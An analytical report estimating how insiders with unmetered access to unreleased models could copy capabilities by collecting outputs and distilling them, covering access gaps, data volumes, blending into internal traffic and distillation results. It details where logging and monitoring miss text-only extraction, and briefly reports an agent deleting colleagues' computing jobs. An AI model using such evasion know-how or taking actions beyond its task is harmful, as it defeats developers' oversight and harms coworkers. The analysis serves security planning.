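# Extracting AI capabilities through outputs: insiders with unmetered access to unreleased models

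## Internal access to unreleased models and what leaves through outputs

Companies that build large AI models use them internally before selling them. During that period, and permanently for some models, only the company's staff, its contractors and a few chosen outsiders can query the model. Most of these people cannot copy the model, but they can send it requests and keep the outputs. Output extraction means taking a model's capabilities or secrets through its outputs alone. How much could someone extract by querying an unreleased model freely, without access to its files?

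The lead insiders have over the public varies from model to model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes a gap of weeks or months between first internal use and a possible release. Its example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that the company's staff could use for at least six weeks before it was announced. That early access was valuable because Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the improvement over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be larger than the improvements between earlier releases. Other models are never meant for release. Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it trains "many different exploratory versions" it does not intend to release, and in August 2026 its staff were making heavy use of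 one called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, gives two measures of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already announced. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent against 50.3 on a test of finding the cause of past research problems at Anthropic, but it was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, perhaps a month of progress.

### Weights, tokens and distillation

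A language model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a much smaller program that applies them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware has the model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about four characters of English. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. For example, a token with a 50 percent chance has a natural log-probability of −0.69, and one with a 1 percent chance has −4.61. Logarithms are useful because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Someone who sees log-probabilities as well as the text learns which other tokens came close, not just which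 one the software picked.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits such training with teaching the company's models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Customers often see a shortened account, called a reasoning summary, instead of the trace.

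Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do it with their own models to get a smaller version that costs less to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls the practice adversarial in *Adversarial Distillation* when someone does it covertly or against the owner's terms. A company distilling its own model, the Forum adds, can use the teacher's internal probabilities and activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to a token), whereas an adversary usually has only the outputs. An insider could fall between these cases, with no permission but perhaps with better training material than any customer gets.

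The simplest way to use stolen answers is supervised fine-tuning. The copier collects prompts and the teacher's answers, then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely, by minimising the sum of −log p over the teacher's tokens, where p is the probability the student gives each token. This requires only saved text, so an insider can continue after losing access to the teacher. Reinforcement learning can use the teacher to grade the student's attempts, but the copier then needs access to the teacher throughout training, because the student produces those attempts as it trains.

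Anthropic's term "distillation attack", as quoted by thezvi, means "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train another model, by someone circumventing controls such as regional restrictions. The term fits outsiders better than staff, because an employee with a working login may have no controls to circumvent.

### Customer access and insider access

Customers get the version of a model that the developer chose to sell, but the developer has others internally. These include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive stages of training, and variants that refuse less, such as Anthropic's "limited-refusal version" of Mythos Preview. Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict some internal access. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, and limited the model to a restricted group before letting staff more broadly use it as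 a coding agent. According to thezvi, Anthropic first made Model 2 available in parts of the company with better controls. These descriptions don't include how many people may query a half-trained checkpoint or a limited-refusal variant. That number matters because a variant with fewer refusals is more useful for training another model in dangerous skills.

Safeguards are the best-documented difference between customer and insider access. When a customer asks Claude Fable 5 for help with hacking, classifiers (programs that screen the traffic) detect the topic and the system falls back to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5, which came out of the same training, scores far higher on skills such as exploit development. A customer who tried to collect the newer model's hacking ability would mostly collect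 the older model's. Inside a company, the filters are sometimes off for ordinary reasons. To learn what a model can do, evaluators test it before release without the cyber safeguards of the finished product, as The Next Web explains in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Internal and external access are not sharply separated here. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to allow fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests only for a smaller, separately approved group, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's commentary. The same commentary describes the controls on OpenAI's internal use of that model as similar to those on external use. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with that release, but it is unclear whether they apply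 to employees.

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold raw reasoning traces in bulk because their monitoring depends on them. Anthropic's monitoring models read the traces of agents (models that act through software tools over many steps), and its researchers review about 50 sessions a week by hand. OpenAI monitors the full record of Astra's work, including its chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies typically obscure the full trace from customers, a practice thezvi attributes to fear of distillation. These accounts don't establish that every employee can call up a raw trace. A safety researcher reading flagged logs has a different kind of access from a programmer using a coding assistant, and the accounts don't cover what the programmer sees.

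There is less evidence about access to log-probabilities. Some commercial interfaces have returned them for a few of the most likely tokens, with some models, while others return only text. Inside the company, the software computes them for every possible token each time it picks one, and people who train or evaluate models routinely work with them. The tools that ordinary staff use may or may not show them, depending on how each company built those tools. The safest assumption is that research staff can get log-probabilities and that most other employees see what a customer sees.

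Insiders seem most obviously freer than customers on price and rate limits, but this freedom is also the least documented. Customers pay by the token or pay a subscription for capped use, and rate limits restrict how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. The company pays for the computing an employee's queries use. Anthropic says its staff use Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent and often give it tasks that last hours or a day, so one person's account can produce a great deal of text in normal work. Neither Anthropic's description of that internal use nor OpenAI's section on Astra's internal deployment gives a staff quota. But computing power is scarce even at these companies, and some teams may well have budgets, so "unmetered" access is a reasonable worst case rather than an established fact about every employee.

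Identity checks work differently for customers and employees. A developer may refuse customers by region or require approval before unlocking sensitive functions. Employees have passed the company's checks at hiring, and their logged queries carry a known name. This deters misuse in a way that doesn't apply to a customer with a false identity, but only if someone keeps and reads the logs. The blog rud.is (2026) reports that in one case Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, an employee's AI use was neither logged nor under automated offline monitoring, and the company noticed because an agent the employee had started deleted other people's computing jobs. Anthropic conceded at the time, in a passage thezvi quotes, that its monitoring still did not cover all employees.

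The existing monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model, so it would have nothing to flag if an employee asked good questions and saved the answers. The threat model in Anthropic's April document excludes intentional misuse by people. OpenAI describes its system as misalignment monitoring, and has extended it from internal use to all tool-using work by outside customers of Astra. One goal Anthropic lists but has not yet reached is to keep comprehensive logs of AI development and search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

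### Employees, contractors and compromised accounts

An employee's access depends on the job. Anthropic's security documents call insiders "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. The company says its current protections aim to keep all staff except these insiders from getting the weights. That larger group, who have a login and a coding assistant but no access to the weight files, is left with output extraction. These employees know what normal use looks like and have ordinary reasons to keep model output on a work computer. They usually lack a way to move the text out of the company, a student model to train, the computing power to train it, and people who know how, so in practice they need a buyer or a new employer.

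Contractors are far more numerous, and the developer often knows less about them. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people converse with models and rate the answers, between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). They produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each on average. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even a person seeking help with known chemical or biological weapons. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the biological classifiers and kept the traffic from any review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts for biological content and found no clearly concerning misuse, but that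 result is not evidence for or against copying. The figures also do not separate released models from unreleased ones.

A contractor's access is normally narrower than an employee's and limited to assigned tasks on a given platform, but it can widen by accident. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a handful of people working for its data-labelling suppliers had used a security flaw to get an API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to the model's interface. The key gave them access to several models for some weeks, including Mythos Preview for about two. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut off the access within a day of learning of it and that nobody took weights. Of the things these contractors could have done with the key, the commentator thezvi would worry most about distillation, but no one has reported that it happened.

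An intruder who compromises an account can reach whatever its owner could, until someone notices or the credentials expire. The nearest public case is again Mythos Preview. VKTR, citing Bloomberg, reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme for it, by guessing the model's location and using a contractor employee's access. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, dates the access some days later and quotes the company as investigating a report about "one of our third-party vendor environments". It is unclear from the published accounts whether the employee took part or had lost control of the login. The date and route are also similar enough to those in the API-key case that both may be the same episode.

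An intruder faces nearly the opposite difficulties from an employee. A rival company or a state that breaks into an account may already have the student model, the computing power and the engineers, but it lacks time and a plausible explanation for its queries. Anthropic's measures against stolen credentials include hardware login keys, a rule that only approved devices can reach systems holding weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic presents these as part of its protection for weights, and it is uncertain how many of them also control access to an ordinary chat or coding tool.

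### Taking outputs and taking weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without further queries to the developer, get the same probabilities for every prompt, see full reasoning traces, and retrain it to drop its refusals. But the weight files are large and closely guarded. Anthropic puts their size at multiple terabytes, requires a second employee to approve access, and caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive parts of its network so that a transfer of that size would take long enough to notice. Text is far more compact, so a limit designed around terabytes is much less effective at stopping it from leaving.

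Someone who takes a model's outputs has only examples of its behavior. They can't reconstruct the weights from any number of ordinary answers, because countless different weights could have produced the same text. (Log-probabilities can reveal some facts about a model's last layer, but far from the whole model.) A student model trained on the outputs has its own design and earlier training, and it falls back on that training for subjects the collected prompts didn't cover. At best, it behaves like the teacher model over some range of tasks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, that range depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtained and partly on the computing power available for training. The teacher's safety measures may not carry over to the student, and in that one respect the student can be as dangerous as the teacher.

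A model's answers also do not contain its training code, its training data, or the scoring programs used in reinforcement learning, although a trace or a well-informed answer may give hints about them. However, companies now use models as internal agents, which often have permission to open files. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally receives "relatively sensitive internal access", which raises the risk of exposing data. If such an agent opens a repository and prints what it finds, source code does leave through the model's output. This leak results from the agent's permissions, since a much weaker model with the same permissions could print the same file.

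## How much text one account could take, and how fast

Copying a model's skills by distillation takes many examples, and an insider can collect them only while the access lasts. Suppose an employee wants 800,000 reasoning traces, as many samples as the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for the distilled models it released in 2025. If each trace is 10,000 tokens long, the set is 8 billion tokens. At four characters per token and one byte per character, it takes up 32 GB, less than the storage of most phones.

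The time this takes depends on how many requests the model answers at once and how fast it writes. Assume it answers 100 requests in parallel (100 streams) and writes 100 tokens a second on each. The account then receives 10,000 tokens a second, or 864 million a day, and has the full set in a little over nine days. Each trace takes 100 seconds to write, so one finishes every second on average. At an assumed list price of $20 per million output tokens, a customer would pay $160,000 for the output. The prompts add little, because 800,000 prompts of 200 tokens come to 160 million tokens, 2 percent of the output, and developers charge less for input.

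Every input here is an assumption. The speed and price are round figures, plausible for a large commercial model. An unreleased model may well be slower if its developer has not yet tuned the software that runs it.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others at the values above.

| Assumption | Range | Days to collect | Cost at list price | Size of the text |
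|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | as above | 9.3 | $160,000 | 32 GB |
| Number of traces | 10,000 to 2 million | 0.1 to 23 | $2,000 to $400,000 | 0.4 to 80 GB |
| Tokens per trace | 2,000 to 50,000 | 1.9 to 46 | $32,000 to $800,000 | 6.4 to 160 GB |
| Parallel streams | 1 to 1,000 | 926 to 0.9 | no change | no change |
| Tokens per second, per stream | 30 to 200 | 31 to 4.6 | no change | no change |
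| Price per million tokens | $5 to $50 | no change | $40,000 to $400,000 | no change |
| Bytes per token | 3 to 5 | no change | no change | 24 to 40 GB |

The collection time is the number of tokens divided by the rate at which they arrive, so doubling the number of parallel streams has the same effect as halving the length of the traces. The number of streams matters most because its plausible range is by far the widest. An employee using a single chat window would need two and a half years, while software that keeps 1,000 requests open would finish in under a day. The speed of each stream can change the collection time only by a factor of a few.

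The copier chooses how many traces to collect. Someone who wants one narrow skill might settle for 10,000, which 100 streams would generate in less than three hours.

Price hardly affects an insider, because the company pays, but it can be decisive for anyone on a budget. Uber caps each employee at $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to The American Bazaar. At $20 per million output tokens, that cap buys 75 million tokens a month, and the example set would take almost nine years to generate.

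### Text compared with weights and probabilities

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter, about 31 times as much as the text in the example. Some current models are larger. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about the industry, gives 2.8 trillion parameters for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion for Qwen 3.8, also Chinese. At one byte per parameter, they would take up 2.8 and 2.4 TB.

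An insider who also saves log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at every step needs about 120 bytes per step, since each candidate takes four bytes to identify and two for its log-probability. For 8 billion tokens that makes 960 GB, about as much as the trillion-parameter model itself. Saving the full distribution, with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, takes 400,000 bytes per step, or 3.2 PB for the whole set. The distributions for just 250 traces would fill as much space as the weights. An insider who could take the weights would have no reason to take the full set of distributions, because the weights are smaller and can regenerate all of them.

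Text is compact because it records only the chosen token at each step, not the probabilities behind the choice. Identifying one token out of 200,000 takes less than 18 bits, or a little over two bytes. A token written out as English text takes about four bytes.

Most tokens are also fairly predictable from the ones before them, so they carry even less information than that. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a way to estimate how much, using log perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts a text by averaging −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. One recent OpenAI model had a log perplexity of about 0.76 on the company's own code. If that is a natural logarithm, each token carried about 1.1 bits that the model could not predict, and 8 billion such tokens would carry about 1.1 GB. A more realistic compressed size for the example is 10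 GB, because reasoning about hard problems is presumably less predictable than code, and ordinary compression programs do much worse than a language model.

The amount of text is a poor guide to its value, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and its full report ran to about 100 pages, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That much text takes up well under 1 MB. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The arithmetic here applies to copying skills, which requires a large volume of text, but a single answer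 can contain a trade secret.

### What "unmetered" leaves in place

Some staff have close to unmetered access. *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a New York Times column reprinted in The Star, reports that workers at AI labs get unlimited use of their companies' tools. That is better evidence than the absence of a published quota, but one sentence in a column doesn't establish that the policy covers unreleased models or every employee.

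Usage can be counted even when it isn't capped. The same column describes internal leaderboards at OpenAI and Meta that rank employees by the tokens they consume, so colleagues may be able to see an uncapped employee's exact total. Companies also track spending. The records Anthropic showed METR, according to the list thezvi quotes, included its spending on running AI agents over time. It is unclear whether Anthropic breaks that spending down by person. The example's $160,000 is a list price, and the developer's own cost is probably a good deal lower, but a manager who reviewed a small team's usage at list prices would notice it. It would not be unique among the heaviest users, since the column mentions one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, who ran up more than $150,000 in a month.

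Computing capacity is the harder constraint. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that shortages of computing power can stop AI companies from serving all the demand they receive. A hundred streams running day and night for nine days therefore displace other work. The effect is small on a model that serves millions of customers, but an unreleased model may run on only a few machines, and colleagues could find their own requests slowing down.

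When use is unlimited, logs are the only check left, if they exist. At Meta, colleagues can look up the prompts behind AI use, according to *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers from The Pragmatic Engineer. Anthropic passes every action of its internal agents through a monitor before the action runs, which meant more than 1 billion agent decisions in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A system on that scale can clearly record who requested 800,000 traces. But it examines actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and a request that only returns text may contain none. Logs can also be incomplete, as with the Anthropic employee whose AI use went unrecorded.

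### One account against normal traffic

Whether the example would stand out depends on how much other activity surrounds it. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a figure of over 30,000 for the company.

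If all 30,000 agents wrote without pause at the speed assumed in the example, the copier's 100 streams would add a third of one percent to the platform's output. But agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. The number of decisions allows a second estimate. A billion decisions in a month is about 1,075 a day for each agent, or one every 80 seconds. If each decision comes with 500 tokens of output (a guess), the platform produces about 16 billion tokens a day, and the copier's 864 million would add roughly 5 percent. An increase between those two figures could pass for an ordinary busy week in the company's total.

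The copying would be easier to notice in per-person figures. If 3,000 people share the platform, which is again a guess, the average is ten agents each and the copier is running the equivalent of 100. But averages are misleading because usage is so uneven. Meta's employees used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Decoder, on a leaderboard covering more than 85,000 people. That is around 700 million tokens each, while the top user averaged 281 billion, about 400 times as much. Some employees had left agents running for hours to raise their scores, and in a workplace like that a very high total is weak evidence of copying.

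OpenAI's heaviest users are in the same range. One engineer processed 210 billion tokens in a week in March 2026, according to the New York Times column. In June, Altman put the top user at about 100 billion a month, less than half of what the engineer processed in that week. The March week may have been exceptional, or the two counts may include different things. Eight billion tokens looks modest next to either figure.

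Comparing total tokens makes the copier look less unusual than it is, because the totals count everything a model processes, and an agent rereads long files and its own earlier work at nearly every step. Peter Steinberger, who created the AI assistant OpenClaw, used 603 billion tokens in 30 days at a cost of $1.3 million, The American Bazaar reports. That works out to $2.16 per million tokens, about a ninth of the output price in the example, which suggests that most of the tokens were cheaper input. If output made up 2 percent of the OpenAI engineer's record week, the engineer received 4.2 billion output tokens. The copier in the example receives 6 billion a week, so its account could be the largest in the company by output even if its total looks unremarkable.

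### How long insiders have a model to themselves

Recent models have spent much longer than nine days in internal use. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it on 7 April 2026. At the assumed speed, one account could have collected the example set four times before the public knew the model existed. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the model scored about 8 points higher on a general capability index than Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months.

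Later models have stayed internal for longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that METR examined. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published on 5 November, more than three months after Model 2 was finished. METR also identified a 2022 model that Anthropic never released. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points to a gap between the later GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

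The end of training only roughly marks when access starts, because some researchers use checkpoints earlier and most staff may have to wait for safety tests. The dates also show that a copied dataset becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic was finishing a new internal model every month or two, so by November anything taken from Model 2 came from a model two generations behind the company's best.

### How much lead is left after training

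A dataset is useful to a rival only after a student model has been trained on it, which takes time, though the computing itself can be quick. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 8 billion tokens by a student with a trillion parameters, all active, takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about 33 hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a hundred times as many as that single pass.

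Most of the delay comes from cleaning the data, trying different mixtures, adding reinforcement learning and testing the result. Three weeks is an optimistic estimate for this work. The likely buyers would need longer because they are short of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

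With six weeks of early access, nine days of collection and three weeks of training, the student would be ready about 12 days before the teacher's announcement. If training took six weeks, it would be ready nine days after. Training time doesn't affect the buyer's lead over a rival who waits for the release and then copies the model through customer accounts, because both have to train. That lead is the full six weeks, plus any extra time the rival needs to collect the data under rate limits.

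Those weeks matter more to some buyers than to others. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The gap can look larger for an individual open-weight model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier, though the error ranges of the two scores overlap.

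Other estimates of the lag differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. All of these estimates compare open models with publicly available closed models. An unreleased model's lead is larger by whatever progress its developer has made since its last release.

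A developer that trails by four months could in principle make up much of that distance by distilling released models, without an insider. Early access adds only the progress beyond the newest release, which is smaller than the time gap suggests. By one estimate in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's capability scores have lately risen about 29 points a year, up from about 15.5 before. At the faster rate, six weeks of progress amount to 3.3 points and three months to about 7. These are upper limits because they assume the student model matches its teacher.

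Model 2 is a less favourable case for the copier. Its 1.5-point lead over Mythos 5 amounts to 19 days of progress at the recent rate, or 35 at the earlier rate. Nine days of collection and three weeks of training would use up most or all of that lead. The copier would do better to target something the model is unusually good at, such as diagnosing past research problems, where its much larger lead could outlast the month that copying takes.

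## Training another model on collected answers

To distill a model from text, the copier chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, discards the poor ones, and trains the student to assign a higher probability to every token in the rest. Quanta Magazine traces the idea of distillation to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers who wanted to replace a cumbersome group of models with a single one. The term originally had a narrower meaning. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of an online course on training language models, it meant training the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution, which text alone does not contain.

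### The loss

Supervised fine-tuning minimises this sum, the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p_S is the probability the student gives that token after reading the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher answers with two tokens, "Canberra" and a full stop. The student leans towards Sydney, so it starts with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 for the teacher's tokens. Training raises them to 0.80 and 0.95:

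Before: L = −ln 0.20 − ln 0.80 = 1.61 + 0.22 = 1.83

After: L = −ln 0.80 − ln 0.95 = 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true. If the teacher had written "Sydney", the same training would have made the student more likely to answer "Sydney". The student also writes nothing of its own during this training and only predicts the next token of text the teacher has already begun, which causes trouble later in long tasks.

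### Choosing prompts and discarding answers

The choice of prompts has a large effect on the result. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed failed requests and badly formatted text, then every question that the student model or a smaller model from the same family could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. When they chose 1,000 at random, or by length alone or variety alone, the student did around 30 percent worse on a mathematics contest. Training on all 59,029 questions worked little better than training on the selected 1,000.

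Wrong answers did surprisingly little harm. A grading model judged only 53.6 percent of the thousand answers correct, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student model to learn the reasoning process.

For agents, the source of the tasks can determine whether training works at all. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 sources. For each source, they used the same teacher to generate 10,000 transcripts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on them. They tested the students on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for repairing real software. The students solved between 0 and 32 percent of the problems, depending on the source.

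Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are often the hardest part to get, especially prompts that come with a software environment for the model to work in. Employees may have an advantage over customers here, because people who develop a model write hard, realistic prompts as part of the job, and their ordinary sessions pair those prompts with the new model's answers.

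Collected answers also need cleaning, even when they come from a strong model. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes a research agent, reports that raw transcripts often contained repetition, calls to tools that did not exist, and failures to retry after an error. Fixed rules removed these faults.

Datasets have grown mostly because answers have become longer. RLHF Book puts Stanford's 2023 Alpaca set at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The account with 100 parallel streams would take 12 days to produce as much text as OpenThoughts 3 and 23 days to match Olmo 3's set.

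### Four uses of a teacher

A model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's phrasing, its way of laying out a solution and, on the subjects the prompts cover, part of its skill. It picks up the phrasing whether or not its developers want it, which natolambert gives as the reason some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

A teacher can also rank pairs of answers. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman describe copiers collecting these rankings as preference data, which the student's developer uses to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Each ranking carries only one bit of information, but it transfers the teacher's judgement about accuracy, tone or detail. If the student wrote both answers, it learns to choose better among answers it could already write, but it isn't shown a better one.

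When the teacher instead grades the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, the student has to find the solutions itself. The teacher supplies the standard of success, which the student may reach by a route the teacher never showed. But the student learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail equally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a strong grader is needed to judge whether someone has translated a large program into another language without losing any features, but not to check a sum.

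natolambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest models in this way, because grading is messy and the price would be too high. Price wouldn't stop an insider, but losing access partway through training would. Saved judgements could replace the live teacher to some extent. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to judge finished coding transcripts from examples containing both reasoning and a verdict. The first stage of its training used the loss given above and took about 15 hours on 128 Huawei chips.

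For each step of a task, a tool-use transcript records the teacher's reasoning, its action (such as running a command or editing a file) and the computer's output. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes the usual procedure for coding, in which a strong agent works on a set of software tasks, researchers save the transcripts, and the student trains on them. The loss normally covers only the teacher's tokens, since the student doesn't need to predict the output of a test program. Training on these transcripts teaches the student working habits, such as which file to open first, when to run the tests and what to do after a failure.

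Copiers can also use a teacher model to sort and correct data they already own. According to Interconnects, most distillation is probably this kind of processing.

### From copied style to copied skill

The first careful test of copying a chatbot gave a discouraging result. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the student models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

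Benchmarks of factual knowledge and programming did not support this. Scores stayed flat or fell as the researchers added more conversations, while larger base models did steadily better. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student trained on the most data did so 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the original model, and nearly all its answers sounded authoritative. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge mistook this style for competence.

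A less frequently cited experiment in the same study was more successful. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 on that test before training on either dataset. Training on the broad conversations lowered its score to 15, but training on the targeted set raised it to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. So even in 2023, a copier could get most of one narrow skill from a small dataset.

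By 2025, students had better base models and could learn from reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their student on the thousand examples they had selected in 26 minutes, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Training raised its score on AIME 2024, a 30-question contest, from 8 to 15. Making it continue reasoning when it would have stopped raised the score to 17, one below that of the Gemini model that generated its examples. The paper also reports scores for other 32-billion-parameter students, including one that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 samples of its R1 model's output.

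| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024, student | AIME 2024, teacher | GPQA Diamond, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untrained | none | 0 | 26.7 | – | 49.0 |
| s1, without forced thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 58.1 |
| R1 distilled model | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 62.1 |

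All four students reached between 79 and 91 percent of their teacher's contest score. The quality of the teacher and the prompts mattered at least as much as the number of examples, since Sky-T1 had 17 times as many as s1 and scored lower. But DeepSeek's large set appears to have helped, because the student trained on it came closest to its teacher's score. The comparison wasn't controlled, and one AIME question is worth 3.3 points.

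The students gained less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's student closed 86 percent of the gap between the untrained Qwen model and R1 on the contest, but only 58 percent on the science questions. This fits the older finding about facts, since a trace can show a method that works on many problems but contains only the facts its own problem required.

Epoch AI estimates that the R1 fine-tuning set contains 6.4 billion tokens, a figure the Center for a New American Security cites. That is 8,000 tokens per sample, so the 10,000 assumed for one account's nine-day collection was slightly high.

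### Coding agents in 2026

Tool-use transcripts have since become the main material for teaching student models to program. In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) collected 207,489 of them from two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, working on 20,000 real changes to public software in nine programming languages. They counted 6.8 billion tokens written by the teachers, about 33,000 per transcript. The account in the example could receive that total in eight days if the model wrote without pause, though an agent would take longer because it waits for programs to run.

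The gain depended heavily on how capable the student already was. A general Qwen model went from 22.0 to 56.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified after training on part of the collection. Another Qwen model, which its developer had already specialised for programming, went from 51.6 to 60.2 percent after training on the full collection. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the specialised model rose from 28.4 to 36.8 percent, closing about a third of the gap to its teachers, which scored 55.4 and 53.6 percent.

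Raoof and colleagues aimed to train agents that were good at more than programming. Training on 100,000 transcripts raised Qwen3-32B's average score across seven benchmarks from 22.8 to 44.8 percent. The gains varied widely. The score rose from 6.8 to 47.8 on a test of using medical records, but only from 28.9 to 32.4 on Aider Polyglot, a programming test.

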